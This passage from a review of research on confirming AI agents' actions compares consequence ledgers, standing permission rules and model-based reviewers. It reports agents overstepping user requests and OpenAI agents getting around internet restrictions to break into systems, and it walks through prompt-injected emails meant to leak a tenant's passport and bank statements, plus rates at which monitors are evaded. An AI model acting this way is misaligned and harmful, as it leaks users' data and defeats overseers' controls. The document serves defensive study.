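The first drop, 22.5 points, is probably real. Its margin of error would be about 12 points either way if all the decisions were independent. The true margin is wider because each person made several decisions, but the drop is still large for chance alone to explain. The second drop is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger's arrangement may help a good deal or not at all.

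The ledger's advantage in speed is a little clearer. People decided about five seconds faster with it than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds), and there is no sign that they decided worse. They still took twice as long with the ledger as with the short description, and they rated both detailed versions as much more demanding than the short one.

The third version added the user's restriction and the log at the same time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing history from the effect of reminding participants of the restriction. The first two versions didn't show the restriction, so unless participants had learned it some other way, they couldn't tell from the invoice email that the auditor should get only totals. A real user would know this, or would at least have known it when they wrote the request. Some of the 22.5 points may therefore come from telling participants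 a rule that actual users don't need to be told.

Nobody saw the consequence statement without the history either. A busy user would probably like that version best, and it remains untested.

The ledger group approved fewer harmful requests than the log group in most kinds of case:

| Kind of harmful request | Approved with the log | Approved with the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violations | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
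| Cumulative violations | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| Any violation in a 12-step task | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Violations that depend on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

(The kinds overlap.) The last row is disappointing because people should need the most help with long chains. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain data that has passed through several intermediate files, and they suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. The three-step display for the bank-statement email would be one example. But with only 30 decisions in each group, the equal counts are weak evidence that the ledger makes no difference.

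The setting was also favourable. Participants had no other work to do and every second request was harmful, much like in the browser game. Even so, they approved 55% of the harmful requests that had a short description. An ordinary user sees hundreds of harmless requests between harmful ones, and 12 decisions are too few for much habituation. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis, which they call exploratory.

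### When the ledger is wrong

Every consequence statement in the experiment was correct. To find out how often real statements would be correct, Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately on 120 harmful and 120 harmless situations they had scripted from 24 pairs of templates.

The monitor recognised 107 of the harmful situations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. On the harmless ones, it raised five false alarms and returned "unknown" twice. Like people, it did worse on cumulative violations, finding 86% of them compared with 95% of local ones. The misses are more worrying than the "unknown" results, which at least give the user a reason to look. If people approved all seven missed situations and treated the rest as they did in the experiment, their unsafe approval rate would be about 29% instead of 24%.

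Removing parts of the monitor showed which ones it depends on. It detected 60% of cumulative violations without the links between files, and 20% without a record of earlier steps. When it couldn't compare the action with the user's restriction, it detected 37.5%, and false alarms rose from five to 15. A general warning about sensitive files evidently works less well than checking the action against what the user has forbidden.

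The tenant set no limit, so the monitor would have nothing explicit to compare the attachment with. It could still show the file's history and let the tenant decide.

The monitor's detection of cumulative violations fell to 75% against a fixed strategy designed to evade it, and to 64% when the record had gaps. When the system blocked every "unknown" with those gaps present, agents finished only 77% of harmless tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing such cases to a person, with a note of what is missing.

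The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In runs with two small language models, this cut the number of harmful actions carried out from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, out of 120 each. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks. The baseline system approved everything, so the comparison doesn't show what a careful person would have added.

### Faster, and more confident when wrong

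An interface can save people time without improving their decisions. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first compared three ways of summarising a browser agent's work for 12 people who had to decide whether its answer was right:

- A flowchart of the main steps. People recognised 39% of wrong answers.
- A short text with links to the evidence. They recognised 52%.
- A checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, plus a list of assumptions the agent had made. They recognised 65%.

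Each summary was tested with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. The order still makes sense, because the flowchart shows a sensible-looking route, while the checklist makes people compare the result with what they wanted. A list of assumptions could be useful in a confirmation too. For example, "The agent assumed that the tenant verification desk acts for your landlord" would draw attention to the weakest point of the passport email.

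The researchers then built the checklist and assumptions into a full interface, with links to highlighted passages in the agent's record. Another 12 people each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two answers out of 48.

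The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was higher with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6. With only 12 people, all these differences are uncertain.

The green check marks probably contributed to this. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface ticked that requirement. One participant reasoned that the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense, and concluded that "the results are correct". The ledger takes its facts from the runtime instead, which removes this source of error, but people could still trust a tidy statement that is wrong.

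Hossain and colleagues report that people's confidence was better calibrated with the ledger than with the log, which seems to contradict the earlier result. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right. Lower is better, and the score was 0.164 with the log and 0.143 with the ledger. But the score also improves when people get more answers right, as they did here, and it can't show how confident they were in the harmful requests they approved. Hossain and colleagues say the next experiment should include false or incomplete summaries, which would test the danger directly.

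*HANSEL* (2026) describes a system that reopens the web pages an agent used for its answer and highlights the relevant passages, so that people can check them on the spot. Fourteen people each verified eight answers, half of them wrong, alternating between HANSEL and a conventional display with links to the sources. They reached the right answer in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it. Those right answers took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without. As with the ledger, the saving in time is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

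A language model chooses what HANSEL highlights, and it found 86% of the pages that mattered. About one in six highlighted passages was irrelevant or not on the page, sometimes because the model presented its own reasoning as text from the page. These errors are tolerable when someone is checking the price of a museum ticket, but they are riskier in a confirmation request, where an attacker would try to get the most important page left out.

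### When people bother to check

Some explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes, while others only reassure them. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest that this is because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance (accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong) only if it makes checking much easier.

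They tested this with mazes. Participants had to choose the correct exit out of four. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference. In large mazes, which are laborious to solve alone, people shown the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions. People given the same path as written directions ("left, up, right") did no better than people given no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer.

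A log of 12 steps is like the written directions in that it contains everything but the reader has to trace it, while a consequence statement is closer to the blue line. This would explain why the ledger saved time, and why players of the browser game could overlook a script displayed directly above the request.

More effort isn't enough if people check the wrong things. In their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants who missed defects had usually run tests and inspected results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Sometimes they also misread the evidence they had. Similarly, a tenant might carefully check the landlord's address and the spelling of the message but never open the attachment.

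The comparison with mazes has limits. Anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong, but sending the tenant's bank statements isn't obviously wrong, because some tenants do want to send them. The simulated AI also always revealed its real path. An agent under an attacker's influence might describe a false path that looks harmless, so the runtime, rather than the agent, has to show the user where the data will go.

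Money mattered too. With a bonus of 50 cents for each correct maze instead of one cent, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A simple inequality expresses the trade-off. Checking is worthwhile if

p × H > c

where p is the chance that a request is harmful, H is the harm that checking would prevent, and c is the effort of checking. Suppose that reading the ledger takes 33 seconds and always reveals the problem. If half of all requests are harmful, reading it pays as soon as a mistake would cost more than about a minute of the user's time. If one in a thousand is harmful, a mistake must cost more than nine hours. A stolen passport easily meets that standard, but a wrong calendar entry doesn't.

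People who approve small things without reading may therefore be acting sensibly. But they have to decide whether to read before they know what is at stake. Few people would expect an email about a moving date to need as much attention as a passport does.

### Which fact makes the difference?

There is little evidence on how showing any single fact affects decisions, so it is unclear whether a designer with room for one more line should use it for the source, the destination or the connection to the task.

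*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study on the connection to the task. The researchers asked 203 people to imagine training a personal assistant. Participants selected the data it would need for various requests and decided which items it could share with tools such as a calendar or a banking service. Some requests included data that wasn't needed, and every question included a warning that this might happen.

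People shared an unneeded item 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised it as unnecessary. So a line such as "sending a date does not require your passport" might prevent many mistakes. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, and people who spot unneeded data may be more cautious anyway. Some of the unneeded data that people knowingly shared was presumably harmless, and Wu and colleagues found that participants were much more careful with things like social security numbers.

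Their results are less informative about destinations. For travel requests, people chose "always share" 44% of the time when the tool was a calendar and 18% when it was a cloud drive. However, the cloud drive requests involved documents such as passport scans, so the data changed along with the tool.

ConLeash lets people choose, in a single dialog, which files may go to which recipients. According to *Options, Not Clicks*, 15 of its 16 participants preferred it to the baseline. Participants also granted lasting permissions with such limits 3.5 times as often as they granted unlimited lasting permissions in the baseline. Narrow permissions do limit later damage, but these figures measure which permissions people like to give, not whether people are better at refusing a harmful request when they see its source and destination.

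None of these studies directly tested whether showing an address's origin improves decisions, though such a test would be simple. Researchers could show the passport email to two groups and tell only one that the recipient's address came from a stranger's message. They could repeat this with a legitimate email whose address also came from a message, to see whether the information helps people distinguish the two emails or only makes them less willing to approve either.

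### Predicting the action before approving it

Another proposal could work with any of these displays. In *Stop Pressing 1*, a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Sabri proposes that users type a short prediction of the agent's next action before they can approve it. The system then compares the prediction with what the agent actually does, rather than with the agent's description.

One argument for this order is that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out. A passport scan addressed to a verification desk should surprise a tenant who has just typed "email my landlord the date".

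The bank-statement email would be less surprising. The tenant might predict "send my landlord the move-in details", which would match the recipient, the subject and even the attachment's name. The tenant can notice a difference from the prediction only if the display shows it, so they would still need the line about the bank statements.

Predictions also take effort, and similar measures have had mixed results. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe earlier research on "cognitive forcing functions", which make people think before they accept an AI's advice, for example by delaying its explanation. These measures reduced agreement with both wrong and right advice. People performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so customers may switch such a feature off.

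Sabri's plan would measure both kinds of error by counting how often people catch planted misbehaviour and how often they object to clean requests. It would compare ordinary confirmation with predictions and with questions that the agent writes to test the user's understanding. A compromised agent could write questions that steer attention away from the harmful part, and the plan would test this too.

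Sabri has also described a pilot in high school computer science classes. A related talk presents a prototype "based on 100 students" that shows questions about a risky change before anyone can approve it. The descriptions of the posters and the talk give no results, so for now prediction before approval is a plausible idea with a sound test plan.

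## Should people decide each time, set rules in advance, or leave it to a model?

An agent's confirmation request is usually one of many. A person may have answered twenty others that morning, and those affect how much attention the person gives the next one, however well it is worded.

Part of the effect is arithmetic, because careful reading prevents harm less often when harmful requests are rare. If one request in ten is harmful, spending 33 seconds on each, as people did with the ledger, is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse than losing five and a half minutes. If a cautious developer adds 90 harmless requests to those ten, the threshold rises to 55 minutes, even though the original ten haven't changed.

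People also accept requests out of habit. In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell varied a consent dialog in a field experiment with about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. People accepted more readily the more the dialog looked like a software licence agreement, which most of them had presumably clicked through many times. Polite wording and buttons that presented the choice as voluntary made them less likely to accept. Habits can apparently carry over between similar-looking dialogs, so people may accept a carefully designed confirmation too readily if it shares a layout with careless ones.

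Warning design can counter the habit of clicking through. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013) measured how people responded to millions of real browser warnings. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, but only about a third of Firefox's. tianpan.co (2026) compares the Chrome figure with the approval rates of coding agents. The two browsers also had different users and handled earlier exceptions differently, so design doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, many people heeded the warnings, so they probably don't ignore every dialog as a rule.

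Anthropic's testers also caught fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had already seen. The obvious remedy is to ask less often, by letting users set rules in advance or letting a model handle the easy cases. Michael and Roesner tested commercial agents and found few options between constant prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode didn't let users approve actions in advance. Codex users could turn on automatic review, but only for every tool in the session at once.

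### One simulated day, three ways to supervise it

Ting Yan compared these approaches in August 2026 in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants lived in the United States and didn't work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day, in which it sorted an inbox, got them to the airport and completed their travel plans. The tasks required 11 of the agent's 18 actions. The other seven went beyond the tasks, which Yan calls overreach.

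Thirty-four people approved or denied every action. For another 44, a model filtered the actions, letting eight through and referring the other ten to the person. The remaining 35 first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically. Everyone saw the same plain description of an action, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass".

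| | Approve every action | Model filters first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After adjustment for differences between actions and their order, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than having people decide each time (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model filter, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The agent completed nearly all the necessary actions in all three groups. The rules removed about seven prompts per person, but setting them took time, and the overall time saved was too small to distinguish from chance.

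Asking people to decide on each action worked best, but they still approved about 40% of the actions that overreached. They approved 94% of the necessary actions, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

Fewer prompts didn't make people more careful, either. The two groups with ten or eleven prompts blocked no more overreach than the group with 18. This suggests that cutting the number of prompts won't help much if people don't see the remaining actions as a problem. It doesn't refute the evidence on habituation, because a session of about eleven minutes is too short for much habituation to develop.

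### Why the rules protected so little

A standing rule settles a decision in advance only if it is set to "allow" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 participants chose it for all four categories. As a result, participants still received prompts for 199 of the 245 instances of overreach in this group, and they approved 133 of those (66.8%). The "never" rules blocked 31 instances, and the "allow" rules let 15 through.

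The share of people who approved each action, among those who were asked, shows what looked harmless to them.

| Action beyond the task | Approve every action | Model filters first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
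| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

The call to the airport costs nothing and sounds helpful, and many travellers would hardly consider it a fault. Excluding it lowers the approval rates to 32%, 40% and 61%, so the gap between the groups doesn't depend on it. People objected most to the public post, whose consequences are easy to picture. Reading private messages or bank transactions changes nothing visible, and most of those asked in the standing-rules group allowed it. But an agent has to read bank details before it can leak them, so a request that seems less alarming can be the first step in a more serious action.

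People who had set rules approved more partly because of who got the prompts. Ten of the 35 had chosen "never" for private information, so only the more permissive participants saw requests to read messages. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if everyone who didn't get a particular prompt would have refused it, the group would have approved 54% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who decided on each action. Having set rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan didn't ask for reasons.

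Stated preferences didn't predict people's choices well either. Before the simulated day, participants had said how they would want an assistant to handle similar situations. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" chose "ask" as the rule, and participants then approved 24 of those actions. People in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Choosing "ask" for actions such as spending was reasonable, because participants didn't know what they would need that day, and someone who bans all spending can't get a ride to the airport. The "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions along with the 31 instances of overreach. But no task that day required the agent to read private information, so a "never" rule for that would have stopped two of the seven kinds of overreach without blocking any necessary actions. Even so, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for private information.

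### What the person added to the model's judgement

The model filter asked people about ten doubtful actions. Seven were the kinds of overreach, and three were necessary: booking the ride, moving an advertising email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary. People approved 46% of the overreach and most of the necessary actions. If the filter had blocked all ten actions instead of asking, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also the three necessary actions.

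Whether that is a good exchange depends on the stakes. Missing a ride to the airport is worse than getting an unwanted insurance policy, but the user notices the missing ride at once and can book another. By contrast, a user may never find out that the agent has read their private messages. Seven kinds of overreach in one scripted day are also too few to show how often such a filter would miss something. Yan cites AmPermBench, a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some actions that needed approval when the user's request was ambiguous.

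Standing rules also need a model, to decide which tools "delete something", for example. Yan built a classifier that reads each tool's name and description, and tested it separately from the experiment. Under a "never" rule, it failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools stopped or questioned unnecessarily from 4% to 7%. Yan concludes that the classifier isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

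The agent in the experiment overreached by itself, with no attacker trying to make its actions look like part of the task, so the results provide little evidence about disguised requests such as the bank-statement email. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited 19 of the standing-rules group's 35 members for that group alone. Among the 94 participants from the random phase, standing rules still did 25 points worse than approving everything, so the later recruits didn't create the difference. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake.

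### Learning rules from earlier answers

If people won't commit to rules, a model could infer rules from their decisions. Wu and colleagues built such a predictor using the answers from their data-sharing study, which showed how often people share items they wrongly believe necessary. For each item, participants could choose to share it always, share it just this once, refuse it just this once or refuse it always. The predictor gives a language model the person's earlier decisions and some background, such as their age and attitude to privacy. It adds recommendations based on people who answered similarly, the method online shops use to suggest products.

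The predictor that Wu and colleagues tested matched 85.1% of people's decisions. Its most confident predictions were 94.4% accurate but covered only about a quarter of the requests, so the user would still have to answer the rest.

These figures are less impressive than they look. The researchers tested the predictor only on lasting answers ("always" and "never"), which made up less than half of people's choices. They left out the cases where someone wanted to decide again next time, which were presumably harder. Of the lasting answers, 69% were "always", so a program that shared everything would have scored 69%, slightly better than the 66.9% the predictor scored with no earlier decisions to learn from. A short history helped a lot, though. With answers to between one and four earlier requests, the predictor scored 77.7%.

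Some errors also matter more than others. The predictor would have shared the data in 15.2% of the cases where people had said "never". As with the Defaulters and Contextuals in the phone studies, it worked best for people who always give the same answer. Its average accuracy was 97.6% for the fifth of users it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst.

Personal background can't replace a history of someone's decisions. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models descriptions of 1,000 real people from five privacy studies, including Wu and colleagues'. The descriptions covered experience with AI, privacy attitudes and, where available, demographics, but no earlier decisions about sharing data. The best model matched 40.4% of people's answers. This isn't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' 85.1%, because most of the questions had four or five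 possible answers instead of two. The models were least accurate for people who used AI a lot, who are also the most likely to have an agent.

As on phones, even a model that predicted people's choices perfectly would copy their mistakes. Wu and colleagues deliberately included unnecessary data in a quarter of the permission questions. Some participants became more careful when they saw it. The share who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68% to 79%, and the share who chose "always share" at least once fell from 83% to 74%. But only 3% of participants shared nothing unnecessary during the study, and nobody got every item right. Participants overshared data that sounded dull, such as the name of a workspace, which they shared needlessly 89% of the time. They also withheld passport details in 54% of cases, sometimes when the task required them.

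### How far does one yes reach?

A system can also turn a user's answer about one case into a broader rule. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents a test system for comparing ways of involving users in permission decisions, and reports tests of six designs in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One design, as Yan describes it, creates rules in this way, and the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

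When the tenant approves sending the landlord the move-in date, for example, the system has to guess what the approval covers. It could cover the landlord, the date, email in general, or only this message. The system could naturally infer a rule that the agent may email the landlord, but that rule would also let the agent send the bank-statement file without asking.

Brigham and colleagues conclude that user input can make an agent considerably safer and that AI help can reduce the mental effort of giving it. No design was best in every situation. They also stress that designers must account for users getting tired, although their own users were simulated.

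### When to ask during a long task

A system can also choose when to ask. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied tasks of 8 to 16 steps in which one early mistake spoils everything that follows. If the agent asks after every step, the user might as well do the work. If it asks only at the end, the user has to search the whole history for the mistake, and the agent has to redo every step after it.

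Their model puts the checks where they minimise the expected total time. For each possible next check, it adds up:

- the time the user needs to confirm the current state;
- if all is well, the expected time for the rest of the task;
- if something is wrong, the time to find the first mistake, correct it, redo the steps after it and finish the task, weighted by the probability that the first mistake happened at each step.

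The model works backwards from the last step, choosing the next check that takes the least effort for each starting point. It needs an estimate of how reliable each step is. Agents that get 90% of steps right finish a ten-step task without a mistake only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), so checks along the way can save more work than they add.

Forty-eight people tried checking a simulated agent's work along the way and checking it only at the end. The tasks were shopping, image editing and a cooking game, and the agent made scripted mistakes. People finished in 229 seconds on average with checks along the way, compared with 265 with a check only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred checking along the way. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early mistakes, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with mistakes in the middle took 2% less time, and those with late mistakes took 4.5%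 more.

In their experiment, Zhou and colleagues didn't compare their schedule with other schedules of intermediate checks, and they studied ordinary errors, not attacks. The distinction between errors and attacks matters because their model counts only time. It schedules fewer checks as an agent becomes more reliable, and would schedule hardly any for an agent that almost never errs by itself. But an agent's good record doesn't make an attack less harmful, and redoing the task can't undo the leak of a passport scan. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include compulsory checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

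Asking early may still help the tenant. It is easier to answer "May the agent open your bank statements to tell your landlord when you're moving in?" than to decide whether a finished file called "move-in details" is all right to send. The question also comes before the agent has mixed the figures with anything else. However, it would be a nuisance in every task that does need the statements, and permission to read them shouldn't count as permission to send them.

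### Dividing the decisions

The best method depends on the decision. "Never" rules are best for data and actions that a user's usual tasks don't need, because these rules work even if nobody is paying attention when a request comes. They would suit many people's identity documents, provided exceptions are easy to make. "Allow" rules are reasonable for routine, reversible actions. A model can handle much of the rest, and its mistakes matter least where the user can undo them. The agent should then ask the user only about actions that are both serious and dependent on the user's wishes, such as showing a landlord proof of income.

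"Ask" is a poor default for everything else. Yan points out that it only postpones the decision to a moment when people often say yes, even though it looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never". Yan suggests showing users, before they choose "ask", which actions would prompt a question and roughly how often. For reversible actions, a short countdown with an option to cancel might replace the question.

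### What "always allow" has to show

Most people will probably create their rules by clicking "always allow" in a confirmation request so they can get on with their work, and they may approve more than they realise, as Robb did. Because that click also approves later actions, the user needs to see which actions the rule would cover.

Suppose the tenant has just approved the harmless email about the move-in date. What happens to the two injected emails then depends heavily on how the system interprets "always".

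| What "always allow" covers | Bank-statement file to the landlord | Passport scan to the "verification desk" |
|---|---|---|
| Sending email | Sent without a question | Sent without a question |
| Email to the landlord | Sent without a question | Agent asks |
| Email to the landlord without attachments | Agent asks, unless it pastes the figures into the message | Agent asks |
| Email to the landlord based only on the user's requests and contacts | Agent asks | Agent asks |
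| This exact email again | Agent asks | Agent asks |

The fourth reading fits the tenant's wishes best, but it works only if the runtime tracks where the text came from. The last reading is safe but nearly useless for email, since people rarely need to send the same one twice, and it makes more sense for commands. AgentScope's *Permission system*, the documentation for an agent-building toolkit, describes suggested rules that cover identical future calls. But an identical command can still do something new, as "npm run analyze" from the browser game would if someone had changed the project's script.

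For other permissions, a label such as "file access" hides the limits on scope. Those limits made most of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues more willing to agree. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a more exact form, in which every permission combines an action with a specific resource. An agent might get permission to read the calendar for 15 October 2026, or for every January, but not to change anything. Before each call, the system subtracts the permissions the user has granted from those the call needs, and refuses the call if any are left.

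Permissions this precise can overlap, so withdrawing one may not end the agent's access. If the user has allowed the agent to read both "January 2026" and "all of 2026", withdrawing the first changes nothing, because the second still covers January. When a user removes a permission, the prompt should show whether the agent can still access the data.

In many research designs, users can't remove a permission once they've granted it. Of the 21 systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed, only six clearly let people change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those only between sessions. Two others adjust their rules based on what the user allows or denies, and the user can't prevent or reverse the changes. A tenant using such a system could create a lasting rule just by answering a question about one email.

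A prompt for a lasting rule should therefore give the action, the recipient, the data it covers, when it ends and how to withdraw it. It should also name something nearby that the rule doesn't cover, because people are poor at working out what a permission leaves out. For the tenant, it might read:

> Until 1 March, let the agent email your landlord without asking you first? You won't see these emails before they are sent. The agent will still ask before it attaches a file or uses anything from your bank statements or identity documents. You can end this permission early under "Permissions".

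Nobody has tested this wording. The tenant would probably want the permission limited to emails "about your move", but the wording omits that limit because ordinary software can't check what an email is about. A model could, but then the prompt would have to disclose that a model decides. The promise about bank statements holds only if the runtime can track their contents into every new message. If it can't, accurate wording would be "The agent may include information from your other files", and the tenant might prefer to keep approving these emails one at a time.

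## Can user confirmation be a security boundary against prompt injection?

Approving emails one at a time protects the tenant only if the tenant refuses the harmful ones, and an attacker who knows how the confirmation works can tailor an email to get it approved. A security boundary is a control that holds even when the attacker knows how it works and can try repeatedly. If the runtime reliably recognises passport scans, a rule that no email may carry one is a boundary, because an attacker who knows the rule and sends a thousand emails still can't get the scan. A spam filter is not a boundary, because some spam gets through and senders can keep rewording it, but it is still worth having. A confirmation can likewise be useful without being a security boundary.

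*Get user confirmation before invoking action group function*, part of the documentation for Amazon's agent-building service Bedrock, presents confirmation as a way to "safeguard your application from malicious prompt injections". Developers can turn it on for particular actions. The agent must then ask the user before taking those actions, but this stops an attack only if the user says no.

### Only users know what they meant

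Wang and colleagues argue that people are indispensable to agent security because it depends on whether an action matches what the user intended, and a written request records that intention imprecisely. A request to "fix this bug" doesn't specify which changes are acceptable, and a user who asks an agent to read a file and follow its instructions unintentionally authorises whatever an attacker put there. A better model can't supply information that the user never gave. Wang and colleagues also consider it circular to guard one model with another, because an attacker who can mislead the first may be able to mislead the second.

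*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) supports the point about intent with pairs of emails that differ in a single clause. Prompt injection detectors performed close to chance at telling the two versions apart. Prompt Guard 2, for example, scored 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether the agent should have acted on the email depended on the user's request. It almost always should have if it had permission to act, and never if it had permission only to read. A detector that looks only at the email can't distinguish these cases.

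These arguments show that the intent has to come from the user, but not that users can recognise a violation of it in a confirmation request. The tenant knows that the landlord shouldn't have their salary, but may not realise that "move-in details" contains it. Wang and colleagues' clearest example of dependable human input is a rule that lets an agent read files in one project folder. Software can check that rule without asking anyone.

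They admit that current approvals work badly and turn users into "OK-button machines". They propose improving the approvals, as researchers did with browser security warnings that most people had ignored. They credit that improvement to simpler language, fewer warnings and safe defaults that apply automatically. But only the simpler language helps people judge a warning, while the other two changes reduce the number of decisions people have to make.

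Wang and colleagues also argue from industry practice, noting that all 21 products they examined kept people involved in security decisions. That argument has been somewhat weaker since August, when Anthropic began replacing most of Claude Code's approvals with an automated reviewer.

### Letting a model answer instead

Anthropic made that change after its experiment in which people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. It also commissioned tests by outside companies. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer against those that succeeded. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

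Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each in July 2026, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models in auto mode. However, attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average when the latest Claude models ran without a reviewer, so the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The attacks were also optimised against an older Claude model, so the test did not include an attacker who knows the defence and keeps adapting to it.

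In the same evaluation, the benefit of a reviewer was clearer with a model that was easier to mislead. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access and 5.8% of the time with OpenAI's own automated reviewer. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. This prevents the agent or a planted email from persuading the reviewer to approve something. It should work well for the passport email, because the tool call has an attachment and a recipient that the user never mentioned. However, the reviewer can't trace values to their sources. If the agent looked up the landlord's address in the mailbox, the reviewer couldn't tell whether it came from the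 landlord or an attacker.

In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it took a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. Wang and colleagues would expect this mistake, because the reviewer had to guess how much a vague request allowed.

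*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts about managing software systems. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves open how far the agent may go or how risky the action is. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped. More than a third of all the changes were of a kind that auto mode's reviewer doesn't examine. Among the rest, it missed 70% of the unauthorised changes and blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

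Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's lower figure for ordinary use. They also tested an early version, in April. Their test included no attacker, but an attacker could wait for an ambiguous request and exploit it.

Anthropic doesn't present auto mode as a boundary either. The company says the reviewer doesn't eliminate risk, and still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An attacker can subscribe to the same product and test attacks until one gets past the reviewer, but can't test them on the tenant beforehand.

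### Rules for what software can decide

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on either a person or a model as the sole safeguard. Its "human weak link" design principle calls for planning for people who misunderstand a prompt or set a policy too loosely. It also objects to using a language model as the final check, because no specification determines which actions the model will allow. If a fixed policy is correctly enforced, a designer can forbid more actions without accidentally allowing any that were already forbidden. Improving a model-based reviewer doesn't give that assurance, and in Apollo's test, 2% of attacks got past the improved version.

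Rules can fail as well, because a rule is a boundary only if it covers every route to the result it forbids. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, got around restrictions on their internet access. They couldn't connect directly, but a shared service for downloading software packages could make requests for them. The agents then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI.

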